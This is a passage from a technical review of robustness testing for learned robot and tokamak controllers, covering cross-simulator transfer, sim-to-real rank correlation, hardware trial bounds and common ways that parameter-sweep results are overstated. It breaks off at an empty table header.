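A mismatch between simulator and machine is a parametric error if some setting of θ removes it, and a structural error otherwise. A torso that weighs 2 kg more than planned is a parametric error. A gearbox can easily cause a structural error. Suppose a gearbox sticks at low speed, so it resists with 10 newton-metres at 0.1 radians per second but only 8 at 1 radian per second. A simulator that models the resistance as f + c · speed can match both values only if the damping c is about −2.2, and no sensible sweep includes negative damping.

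Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, make the distinction precise for robots with motors at their joints. They write the altered physics as the nominal physics plus an extra torque:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact(s) = τ_motor + τ_extra(s; θ).

Here q lists the joint angles and s is the robot's full state. The terms on the left describe inertia, velocity-dependent forces, gravity and contact in the nominal model. Each θ gives one function τ_extra, and the simulator's equations determine which functions are available. Domain randomization includes the real robot only if the robot's own extra torque is one of these functions. A policy may still tolerate a structural error, but a parameter sweep doesn't test this.

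### Isaac Gym and MuJoCo

Many researchers train walking robots in Isaac Gym, which simulates thousands of copies of the robot at once on a graphics card, and then test them in MuJoCo, which is slower but usually more accurate. The two simulators use different contact solvers and time-integration methods.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, ran one policy in both. It controlled the legs of a four-legged Unitree B1 with an arm on its back. With the arm held at three heights, the robot followed the same 23-second series of commands. These are the average errors in turning speed, in radians per second:

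| Arm height | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.231 | 0.123 |
| Middle | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| High | 0.114 | 0.122 |

In Isaac Gym, whose PhysX engine corrects contacts with rigid impulses, the robot kept oscillating from side to side when its arm was low. MuJoCo's softer constraints removed the oscillation but let the feet slide while the robot stood still. MuJoCo has a setting that resists sliding, and when Liu and colleagues raised it to 100 times its default, the sliding almost stopped. They warn that the low errors in this version come from unrealistic traction rather than a robust policy. If a tester tunes the second simulator until the policy passes, the test is no longer independent.

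The oscillation with the arm low did not persist on the real robot. The robot shook with the arm high instead, although the turning error in that pose was not unusually large in either simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect that the policy overcompensates for ground contact. Another possibility is that the raised arm flexes, which neither simulation would show because both treat the links as rigid.

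The two programs can also share other errors. Liu and colleagues built their MuJoCo model from the robot's standard description file, so a wrong mass in that file would carry over to any simulator that loads it. Simplified motor models are another likely shared error. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a fault in simulated manipulation tests in which a robot puts an object in the right place, the contact solver throws it out, and the benchmark records a failure. The benchmarks in that study run on PhysX and MuJoCo, so agreement between the two engines would not rule out this kind of fault.

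Simulator defaults can also cause failures. Isaac Gym sets rotor inertia, the resistance of a motor's spinning part to changes in speed, to zero by default. The walking policies in *SKooP* (2026) failed in MuJoCo with that value. With a small positive inertia, as any real motor has, none of the reported runs failed, even at the edge of the training ranges for friction and added mass. However, the robot followed turning commands less accurately than in Isaac Gym. A tester who copied the training parameters exactly would have recorded a failure caused mainly by an unrealistic motor model.

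Researchers can also choose a second simulator because it includes a part that the training model simplifies. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) trains behaviours in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, then transfers them to a MuJoCo model that has been checked against the hardware and includes the closed loops in the robot's linkages.

### Policies that fail in the second simulator

Gu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Humanoid-Gym*, released a package that made the Isaac Gym to MuJoCo test easy to repeat. During training, the package varies friction from 0.1 to 2.0, payload by up to 5 kg either way and delay up to 10 milliseconds. They adjusted the MuJoCo model until its leg movements closely matched those of a real robot, then ran policies on two humanoids, 1.2 and 1.65 metres tall. The policies walked on flat and uneven ground in MuJoCo and transferred to the real robots. The paper gives no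 success rates, so it supports the claim that transfer is possible but no claim about how often it works.

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, measured this more systematically. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to copy 14 human motions and counted an attempt as failed if the average body position was ever more than half a metre off. They matched friction, motor gains, time steps and other settings across simulators as closely as they could. The table gives success rates for policies trained in a single simulator without parameter randomization.

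| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both come from Nvidia and use PhysX, yet policies transferred badly between them. Whether two simulators have different names or engines is therefore a poor measure of how much they differ.

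For one motion, Lei and colleagues also tested policies trained with randomized parameters. The policy trained in Isaac Gym succeeded in every attempt in Genesis but in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo. The reported rates are consistent with ten attempts per motion. If they had used only Genesis as the second simulator, the policy would have looked fully transferable.

Training in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together raised the success rate in MuJoCo to 56% over all 14 motions. That is far above the rates for Isaac Sim or Genesis alone but only six points above Isaac Gym alone, a difference about the size of the sampling error if each rate comes from 140 attempts. Lei and colleagues also give a proof that a mixture of simulators is closer to reality than any single one. The proof assumes that reality lies closer to some blend of the simulators than to any of them. If one simulator were exact,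 mixing in the others would make the match worse.

Cha and colleagues provide the clearest case of a policy that handles parameter changes but fails under structural ones. They trained TOCABI, a 100 kg humanoid, in Isaac Gym with three methods. The first was ordinary domain randomization. The second, ERFI, adds random torques to the joints. The third, their own, computes the added torques from the robot's state, using a small neural network with new random weights each episode. Such a network can imitate many kinds of springy joints or soft ground without anyone specifying them.

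In Isaac Gym, the domain-randomized policy completed 94.1% of 2,048 episodes within its training ranges and 89.5% when the ranges were 10% wider. The results in MuJoCo were very different. The command was to walk forward at 0.8 metres per second, and the first three rows of the table give the average speed.

| Test in MuJoCo | Domain randomization | ERFI | State-dependent torques |
|---|---|---|---|
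| Nominal motors | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Highest joint damping and friction from the randomization ranges | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Springs in the joints | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Soft, rough ground and altered feet | All three seeds fell within 6 seconds | Two of three seeds fell | No seed fell |

The domain-randomized policy was already slow in MuJoCo without springs or soft ground, so the change of simulator accounts for part of the loss. Its average speed of 0.42 in this nominal test implies an error of at least 0.38, which is hard to reconcile with the typical speed error of 0.20 that the paper reports for the same method and command in another test.

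The springs are an odd stand-in for a flexible gearbox because they pull each joint back towards its starting angle, whereas a real gearbox flexes between the motor and the link. Joint stiffness is also an ordinary MuJoCo parameter that a tester could sweep. It counts as a structural error here only because the training model had no springs.

Some policies transfer between simulators without difficulty. *UniLab* (2026) trained policies in each of two simulation back ends and tested them for 100 episodes in the other. It kept each policy's original reward weights, so a change in scoring could not explain a difference in return. Locomotion, a dance and a wall flip succeeded every time in both directions, and only a shuttle run got noticeably worse.

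A test in a second simulator is more informative if it repeats the perturbations. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a policy trained in Isaac Lab stood up from every starting pose in MuJoCo when nothing pushed it. But with sideways pushes above 100 newtons, it recovered from lying or sitting in fewer than a quarter of trials.

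Differences between training runs can look like differences between simulators. *PhySA* (2026) reports a training method that reduced a humanoid's joint acceleration by 59.5% in one MuJoCo run but by only 2.2% in Isaac. Three further MuJoCo runs gave an average reduction of 7.2%, and neither this nor the Isaac reduction was statistically significant. The 59.5% reduction was probably due to chance, so it is not good evidence that the benefit depends on the simulator.

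The tester also needs evidence that the second simulator is a fair test. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines simulators that are neural networks trained on recorded motion. It builds a separate MuJoCo model of the four-legged ANYmal D and requires, as a condition set in advance, that a previously released policy walk in it. That policy did walk, but policies trained in the study's own from-scratch simulators all fell or stood still. The simulators with the smallest errors one and eight steps ahead did not produce walking policies, and the ranking by prediction error was partly the reverse of the ranking by walking performance, so accurate short-term prediction does not guarantee that a simulator is good for training.

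### How well simulated scores predict real ones

A simulator can be wrong about every success rate and still identify the best controller. Researchers measure this by testing several policies in simulation and on the robot, and comparing the two rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of policies and dᵢ is the difference between policy i's two ranks. (The formula assumes no ties.) It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

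*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, discussed below, provides an example. With a changed visual scene, five policies finished in the order E, C, A, D, B on the real robot and C, E, B, A, D in a simulator called REALM. Policy B is two places off and the others are one place off, so Σd² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Pearson's correlation, r, uses the scores and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Rank violation, as *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it, measures how serious the simulator's ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real score from any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. Swapping two policies whose real scores differ by one point therefore has little effect on this measure.

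Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) set the pattern for such studies in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They scanned a laboratory room, built a copy of it in the Habitat simulator, and ran nine navigation policies in both. Each policy made 45 real trips on a small wheeled robot. With simulator settings like those of a 2019 competition, simulated and real success rates correlated at only r = 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real results varied widely.

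The policies had learned to exploit a flaw in Habitat, where a robot that hit a wall slid along it and could take shortcuts through places where a real robot would stop. A sweep over movement noise alone would have left this flaw in place at every setting. Kadian and colleagues searched over 11 noise levels with sliding on or off. The best combination, no sliding and no noise, raised r to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, r rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

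They used the same nine policies and room to choose the best of these 22 combinations and to compute the final correlation, so that correlation is probably somewhat too high. But the sliding problem has a clear physical explanation, and fixing it should help with other policies too.

*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found an even larger effect of matching the test to reality. On four manipulation tasks, results on real robots had a correlation of −0.475 with results on a general simulated benchmark and 0.895 with results in simulations built to resemble the real set-ups.

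*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five vision-language-action policies and 1,115 real trials. It also checks whether the same kinds of change do the most harm in simulation and in reality. The table scores each kind of change from 0 (the least harmful for a policy) to 1 (the most harmful), averaged over the policies.

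| Test | Mean rank correlation | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Real robot | | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

A developer who used VLA-Arena to decide what to fix first would work on layout changes, but new objects hurt performance the most on the real robot. A parameter sweep can mislead in the same way if the simulator exaggerates one parameter's effect. This study didn't vary dynamics parameters, so it can't show how often this happens with mass or friction.

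Rank correlations from five policies are also quite uncertain. If the simulated order were random, ρ would still be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time, and the probability falls below 5% only for values of 0.9 or more. The averages cover several kinds of change and are more reliable than a single correlation, but they all come from the same five policies. After a little more training in REALM, the policies' mean rank correlation rose to 0.875.

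Two smaller studies show why rankings and success rates should be examined separately. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulated reconstruction of the workspace ranked three policies correctly on each of two tasks, although nearly all its success rates were 7 to 14 points too low. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), the simulated success rates were closer to the real ones, but the order was wrong. One policy succeeded in 40% of real trials and 31% of simulated ones, and the other in 35% and 39%. The rank violation is small because the real difference is only five points. Confirming it at 95% confidence would take roughly 700 real trials per policy.

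Learned simulators have also given encouraging results. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong positive correlations on four manipulation tasks, with 20 starting configurations each. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies, and its correlation improved with the number and variety of trials.

Most of this evidence comes from camera-guided arms. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) separates errors in what a robot perceives from errors in how it moves. More realistic visuals can fix perception errors without fixing movement errors, so a high correlation for a camera-guided arm is weak evidence that a simulator can rank walking controllers under changed friction.

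### What a few hardware trials can establish

A trial on the real machine includes every structural error, known or unknown. Its weakness is the small number of trials. The earlier bound on the failure rate p after n independent trials without a failure has a simple approximation at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3/n approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At 95% confidence, ten trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% (the approximation gives 30%), and 300 are consistent with a rate of up to 1%. The navigation robot in Kadian and colleagues took six minutes per trip, so 300 trips would take 30 hours. If one of the n trials fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

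The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials. Three hundred walks by one robot on one floor are 300 episodes at nearly the same θ, so they provide little information about a robot with a worn gearbox. The random-draw guarantee described earlier would require 459 independently drawn robots, more than most laboratories have.

In the hardware tests of Cha and colleagues, the comparison between training methods depended heavily on the test conditions. On an uneven and slippery laboratory floor, policies from all three methods followed their commands about equally well. On a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every domain-randomized policy fell, some of the ERFI policies fell or veered badly, and all the policies trained with state-dependent torques made it across. The methods ranked in the same order on soft ground in MuJoCo, so the structural test in simulation predicted the hardware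 result better than the wider parameter ranges in Isaac Gym did. But if the researchers tested three policies per method, as they did in simulation, three successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%.

A fall on hardware is strong evidence of a problem, but it may not show the cause. Cha and colleagues fitted new feet that changed the contact with the ground and added 3 kg to each leg. If the robot had fallen with these feet, they would have needed further trials to separate the two effects. Simulation is better for that kind of diagnosis if the simulator reproduces the fall.

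### Learned controllers on tokamaks

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. Stretching the plasma vertically improves confinement but makes it unstable, so a controller must keep adjusting the coil voltages. If the controller loses control, the plasma can hit the wall and put large forces on the machine. Experimenters therefore can't test a controller by pushing it to failure hundreds of times, as they can with a simulated Hopper.

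In 2022, Degrave and colleagues trained policies in the plasma simulator FGE and ran them on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describe and build on that work, using the same basic design. The policy reads 92 measurements and sets 19 coil voltages, 10,000 times per second. Three plasma properties vary between training episodes but stay fixed during each one: the electrical resistance, the normalized pressure, and the safety factor at the plasma's centre, which describes how the magnetic field lines twist. Noise in the sensors and power supplies changes at every step.

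This is domain randomization over three physical parameters within one set of plasma equations. Tracey and colleagues' simulated tests mostly compare training methods. On a simple holding task, a stricter reward reduced the average error in the plasma's outline from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres over five training runs. The 2022 policies let the plasma current settle at a slightly wrong value. Giving the policy its average past error as an extra input greatly reduced this bias in simulation. A network with memory could have computed that average itself, but Tracey and colleagues thought such a network was more likely to overfit to the simulator's dynamics.

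A broad parameter sweep would take a lot of computation here. At training speed, FGE needs about five hours on one processor core for an episode of 10,000 steps, so the earlier 81-run sweep, with 20 episodes per run, would take about 8,100 core-hours. A finished policy would run faster because it explores less.

Experiments on TCV tested the policies against real structural error. The 2022 work produced elongated plasmas, a "snowflake" shape, and two separate plasmas at once. Tracey and colleagues report that new TCV experiments confirmed their simulated improvements. These results are impressive evidence of range but weaker evidence of reliability, because the researchers train a policy for each experiment and so can't pool discharges of different shapes as repetitions of one controller. A single successful discharge is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. Each discharge contains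 10,000 to 20,000 control steps, but they all belong to one trial on one plasma.

Other groups use different simulators. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes training for the DIII-D tokamak in NSFsim, which models the plasma's magnetic and kinetic behaviour together. *Praxist* (2026) includes a simulated controller for a machine like the British tokamak MAST-U, using the simulator FreeGSNKE. It compares this controller with a conventional baseline in the same simulator, but cautions that the baseline does not independently reproduce MAST-U's control system. A policy trained in one of these simulators could be tested in another as the held-out simulator. However, NSFsim and FreeGSNKE both solve the Grad–Shafranov equation, which assumes that the forces on the plasma balance at every instant, so training in one and testing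 in the other would not expose an error in that assumption.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, built their simulator from recorded discharges. It switches to a new linear model every 10 milliseconds, based on measurements from that discharge. To match the recorded behaviour under the machine's existing controller, they had to multiply the simulated plasma position by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for another, and add noise. Factors this large may correct a simple scaling error in the measurements, or they may compensate for a structural error that would differ under another controller.

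They trained the policy on the reconstruction of one discharge and tested it on another. The policy used less voltage than the existing controller but followed the target less accurately over the whole test. A conventional controller designed from a simplified model of the training discharge never settled within 5 millimetres of the target until they added a correction for accumulated error. Adding the same kind of correction to the learned policy gave it the lowest accumulated error of the five controllers. The corrected policy followed the target on four reconstructed discharges, including the training one, without further adjustment. Such a correction removes a constant offset whether its cause is parametric or structural, which may explain why both groups of tokamak researchers used it.

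On the real machine, the learned controller kept the plasma stable in more than ten discharges. Xing and colleagues compared it with the existing controller in seven discharges. Its average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the existing controller's, and it used less coil effort. If there were only ten attempts and all succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

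That limit is not as poor as it sounds for this machine. In an earlier series of 251 discharges under the existing control system, about 29% ended in a disruption caused by loss of vertical control. A controller with that failure rate would complete ten discharges in a row only about 3% of the time. But the learned controller controlled only part of each discharge, 200 milliseconds in one published example, and the existing system ran the rest. A fair comparison would measure how often the existing controller failed during windows of the same length in similar plasmas.

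## How sweep results come to be overstated

A tester can run any of these tests correctly and plot the results accurately, but still overstate what they show. This usually happens through ordinary choices, such as which parameter to change, how to score a run, or how to word the result. In most of the cases here, the researchers disclosed their choices, so others can check how those choices affected the conclusions.

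### Choosing the test after seeing results

Suppose a new method is exactly as robust as an old one, and a tester compares them on eight parameters. If the new method has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better on each parameter by luck, and the eight results are independent, it has about an 18% chance of looking significantly better on at least one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a statistical correction for studies that make many comparisons, but if a paper reports only the parameter that favored the new method, readers can't apply the correction because they don't know about the other comparisons.

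The size of the change matters too. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) tested three simulated robots whose joint motors were too strong or too weak by up to a fraction ε. Each motor's error stayed fixed throughout an episode. In the harshest version, an optimizer searched for the errors that lowered the return most.

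To choose ε, they first ran this search at five strengths, from 0.1 to 0.5, on policies trained offline on recorded data. They settled on 0.3 for the Hopper and HalfCheetah, where larger errors did little further damage, and on 0.5 for the Ant, where the return had fallen below zero. For their last experiment, they lowered the Ant's value to 0.3 because training at 0.5 had not worked well enough. Three offline methods averaged −1,280 on the Ant at a strength of 0.5 and 1,689 at 0.3.

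Such pilot runs are useful because a test can't rank policies if they all pass or all fail, and the tester can't always guess a suitable strength in advance. Ayabe and colleagues published the whole curve for the offline methods and found the same ranking with a second set of training data. But the curve leaves out the online methods, which learn by interacting with the simulator. Their main finding, that offline policies are more fragile than online ones, therefore comes from a single strength per robot.

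A tester can also pick a change that looks severe but hardly affects the policy. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language-action policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. Their strongest blur altered the camera images by 13% yet cut the policy's performance to a third of nominal. Their brightness change altered the images about seven times as much and had almost no effect. The policy kept 95% of its performance under the strongest change in gravity. Someone who tested only brightness and gravity could call this policy robust to large changes in both its images and its physics.

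Testers can avoid most of this by fixing the parameters and ranges before they see any results, as Herremans and colleagues did for the Hopper by copying an earlier paper's choice. If they need pilot runs, they can use one group of trained policies to set the range and report results from another. Wang and colleagues did something similar in *GEM*, tuning their method's test-time settings in separate validation runs before measuring its final performance. Pinto and colleagues dropped Swimmer from their sweeps because it was insensitive, but they reported the omission, so readers can at least count it.

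### Test values inside the training range

RobustRLlib's mildest locomotion tests, which make up 18 of the 72 locomotion conditions, lie exactly on the edge of the ranges in which the domain-randomized method DR-SAC trained. Chen and colleagues describe their default procedure as training on the nominal task and introducing changes only at test time. That description doesn't fit DR-SAC, though their appendix lists its training ranges.

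The overlap has little effect on their main result. DR-SAC is one of 14 robust methods, so if each method counts equally, a boost of 14 points for DR-SAC would raise the group's average by one point, compared with the group's 10.3-point lead at the mildest level. The overlap matters more for judging how well DR-SAC itself performs under unfamiliar physics.

Chen and colleagues separated the two kinds of test more clearly for the simulated G1 humanoid. They ran each policy under 31 conditions: six inside the reference training ranges, eighteen on their boundary, five beyond them, and two nominal. The performance score uses only the five conditions beyond the training ranges. The survival score is less strict because it covers delays from 20 to 80 milliseconds, and the reference training range already includes 20 to 60.

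Overlap between the training conditions and the sweep can also favour the baseline. In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024) introduced EWoK, which samples several possible next states from the simulator during training and tends to continue from the bad ones. They compared it with domain randomization on Cartpole. For each parameter in the sweep, they trained a separate domain-randomized policy on variations of that parameter, while EWoK trained only on the nominal physics. They acknowledge that this gave domain randomization an advantage. EWoK still performed better away from the nominal values, which is more convincing than the same result from an even comparison.

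Testing inside the training range is reasonable for some purposes. An engineer who knows that a robot will never carry more than 2 kg can train it with loads from 0 to 2 kg and should test it there. The result is overstated when it is presented as evidence that the policy tolerates physics outside that range. Shading each method's training range on the robustness curve would prevent this, because readers could see which points lie outside it.

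### Scores that leave out failures

RobustRLlib's overall score averages the conditions within each factor, then the factors within each task, then the tasks, so each of the Hopper's 24 altered conditions counts for 1/24 of the Hopper score. A policy that scored 0 under one of these conditions and 100 everywhere else would score about 96 on the Hopper and average above 99 over the six online tasks. This average suits a comparison of 20 algorithms, and Chen and colleagues also plot the detailed results. But when the claim is that one controller is robust, the zero may be the most important result, so a report should give the lowest score alongside the average.

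Normalization can hide differences between tasks. In RobustRLlib, a score of 100 on the Hopper matches a reference expert. On one maze task and the lunar lander, it matches what IQL, a standard offline algorithm, achieved in the unchanged simulator. A score of 90 therefore represents a different level of skill on different tasks. This does not affect the order of methods within a task, because every method shares the same reference values.

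The choice of baseline can make a much bigger difference. For each family of robust methods, Chen and colleagues report the gain over the algorithm that each method modifies and the gain over the average of all six standard algorithms. The brackets show 95% intervals.

| Family of robust methods | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
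| Online, altered training environments | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, altered learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, generative models | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The three generative methods all build on IQL, which makes theirs the cleanest comparison. They beat the standard average by 9.8 points but IQL itself by only 2.5, and that interval includes zero. About three-quarters of their apparent robustness gain therefore comes from IQL being a strong algorithm. A paper that printed only the right-hand column would credit the new methods with all of it. (The two columns don't always cover the same methods. In the altered-data family, only one method has a matching base algorithm.)

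Return can also leave out something the user cares about. In RobustRLlib's drawer task, a simulated arm has to pull a drawer open more than 0.30 metres. Two policies, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO, both had a performance of 99.6% over fourteen changes beyond the reference training ranges. Chen and colleagues also measured how often the arm stayed within a budget for joint-limit costs, and found that it did so in 84% of episodes with SPiDR-PPO and in none with DR-PPO.

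DR-PPO was trained only to open the drawer, while SPiDR-PPO was trained with the budget as a constraint. DR-PPO may well exceed the budget in the nominal simulator too, so its 0% isn't evidence that changed physics caused the violations. But if the sweep had measured only drawer openings, the two policies would have looked equally ready for a real arm. If a machine has limits on joint travel, force or temperature, the tester should plot how often the policy stays within them at each parameter value, next to the return.

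### Few training seeds and misleading error bars

Results in reinforcement learning vary a lot from one training run to the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two influential studies of this problem. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues changed only the training seed on simulated locomotion tasks, and the results differed so much that comparisons between algorithms were unreliable. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined results on a set of Atari games. When they accounted for uncertainty, several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed.

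Practice has improved since then. According to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), researchers now typically report the mean and standard deviation over 5 to 20 training runs, though reproducibility is still a concern. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, checks how many runs are enough by using 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With three seeds, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped for most of training and their ranking was unclear. Ten seeds narrowed the interval to about 5% of the mean on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. On most tasks, seeds beyond the fifth narrowed it only slightly. But results on some tasks looked settled after a few seeds when they weren't, and the problem couldn't be detected from the interval.

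The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference between two methods, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level is

n ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)² seeds per method.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, gives an example in which scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds. Detecting a gain of 0.05 then takes 16 seeds per method, detecting 0.03 takes 44, and detecting 0.02 takes about 99. Robustness scores can be much noisier. If the spreads in the RRLS tables are standard deviations, confirming M2TD3's small worst-case lead over domain randomization on the Hopper would take about 440 seeds per method.

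Error bars can make a few seeds look like many. Take the earlier made-up case of five policies, four of which return 3,000 and one 500, and suppose each policy gets the same return in all 20 of its test episodes. The mean is 2,500, and a paper could put any of these bars around it:

| What the bar represents | Half-width |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation between policies | 1,118 |
| Standard error of the mean | 500 |
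| 95% interval for the mean, from five policies | 1,388 |
| 95% interval that treats all 100 episodes as independent | 199 |

*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that a standard deviation describes how much the runs vary, whereas a confidence interval describes how uncertain their mean is. Either can be useful if the caption identifies it. The ±199 interval is wrong as a statement about the training method, because running the same policy 20 times provides no information about what the next training run will produce. The ±1,388 interval is also flawed, because it extends to 3,888, which is higher than any policy scored. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends bootstrap intervals for skewed results like these. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data and records how much the mean changes. Chen and colleagues average each seed's 20 episodes first and then resample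 the seeds, so extra episodes don't count as extra training runs.

Papers don't always make the distinction clear. Ayabe and colleagues list the return of the online algorithm TD3 on the undisturbed Hopper as 3,439 ± 2. The ± was calculated over 1,000 test episodes, so it doesn't show that TD3 would produce an equally good policy every time. *Fuz-RL* (2026), on robust and safe reinforcement learning, reports results "across 10 episodes with 10 different random seeds". The seeds could refer to ten trained policies or to ten random starts for one policy, and only the former would measure the reliability of training.

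Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of the results before averaging. Wang, Gadot and colleagues used it for EWoK, with 5 to 40 seeds depending on the experiment. The interquartile mean gives a stable comparison of training methods, but it can remove the failures that a robustness test is meant to find. In the example above, dropping the highest and lowest of the five policies gives an average of 3,000 and hides the failed policy. Plotting one thin line per seed behind the average would keep it visible.

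Reporting the best policy causes a related problem. Chen and colleagues tested the final version of almost every policy, but for the offline method RFQI they used the best version saved during training. They did so because RFQI's original procedure does, and because they thought a common rule would have broken the method. However, this lets RFQI choose among saved versions, which the other methods can't do. Selecting the best policy is legitimate when a user will run only one, provided the tester measures it again on new episodes and reports the number of candidates.

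*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter routine for automated research on aerospace control. The system measures how much an unchanged baseline varies between seeds, retrains its best candidates with new seeds, and accepts one only if it beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations and meets the safety limits on every new seed. This would reject many small but real improvements, which may be acceptable when the claim is about safety.

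### Two opposite errors in a grid minimum

Both errors described earlier affect the lowest return on a grid. Untested points can make it too high and noise can make it too low, so it may be a less cautious number to report than it looks.

If N cells have the same true return J, and each measurement averages n episodes with a standard deviation of s, the lowest measured value will on average be

J − c · s/√n,

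where c grows slowly with N. For normally distributed errors, c is 1.54 for 10 cells, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.

For example, suppose a Hopper policy has a true return of 3,000 in all 1,000 cells of a grid but only 1,800 at one parameter combination between cells. With s = 500 and five episodes per cell, the standard error is 224 and the lowest measured return will be about 2,275. That is 725 below the true minimum on the grid and 475 above the true minimum over the uncertainty set. If the tester runs 500 episodes per cell instead, the lowest measured return rises to about 2,930. The measurements are ten times as precise, but the reported minimum is further from the true worst case. A finer grid might include the combination that returns 1,800, but it also has more cells, and so more chances for noise to lower the measured minimum.

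The bias also affects comparisons between methods. With five episodes per cell, it lowers the grid minimum by about 290 points for a policy whose episode returns have a standard deviation of 200, and by about 1,160 points for one with a standard deviation of 800. The steadier policy would therefore have the higher grid minimum even if both had the same expected return in every cell. A user may still prefer the steadier policy, but then the variation should appear as a separate number.

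These figures assume that the policy performs equally well in every cell, which is when the bias is largest. If one cell is far worse than all the others, it will have the lowest measurement regardless of luck, and the bias almost vanishes. Rerunning the lowest cell with new starts, as suggested earlier, gives an unbiased estimate for that cell, but another cell may be slightly worse, so any remaining error makes the policy look better than it is. The search methods described earlier are better for finding failures between the cells.

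*GEM* addresses the reverse of this noise problem. Its policy compares many candidate actions and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Wang and colleagues point out that with more candidates, the chosen action is more likely to be one whose value the network has overestimated. Their method subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimate before choosing.

### Claims broader than the tests

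Authors often call a controller "robust to dynamics changes" after sweeping two parameters in one simulator. Abstracts have little room for detail, and many readers see only the abstract. The methods section is usually precise, so it is worth checking the abstract against it.

Wang, Gadot and colleagues write in their abstract that their experiments range from simple Cartpole to high-dimensional simulated environments in the DeepMind Control Suite. Those high-dimensional environments are three tasks for the same two-legged walker: standing, walking and running. The researchers changed its joint damping, thigh length, torso length and action noise, one at a time. Their convergence proof assumes that the probabilities of the next state stay within a set distance of the nominal ones. They acknowledge that the physical changes don't fit this assumption and present the sweeps as a test of whether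 their method, EWoK, works beyond its theory. The sweeps support that claim, but not one about combined changes or other bodies. The abstract also omits that EWoK earned less reward than the standard algorithm on the running task in the nominal simulator.

Herremans and colleagues claim significant improvements in perturbed MuJoCo environments. They tested two environments, the Hopper and the Reacher arm, changing one or two parameters at a time. In their list of contributions, but not in the abstract, they describe these tasks as having limited complexity.

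Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline methods are significantly more vulnerable than online ones to both random and worst-case motor errors. The table gives the share of the undisturbed return that each group kept, calculated from their averages over three methods.

| Robot | Random errors, offline | Random errors, online | Worst-case errors, offline | Worst-case errors, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
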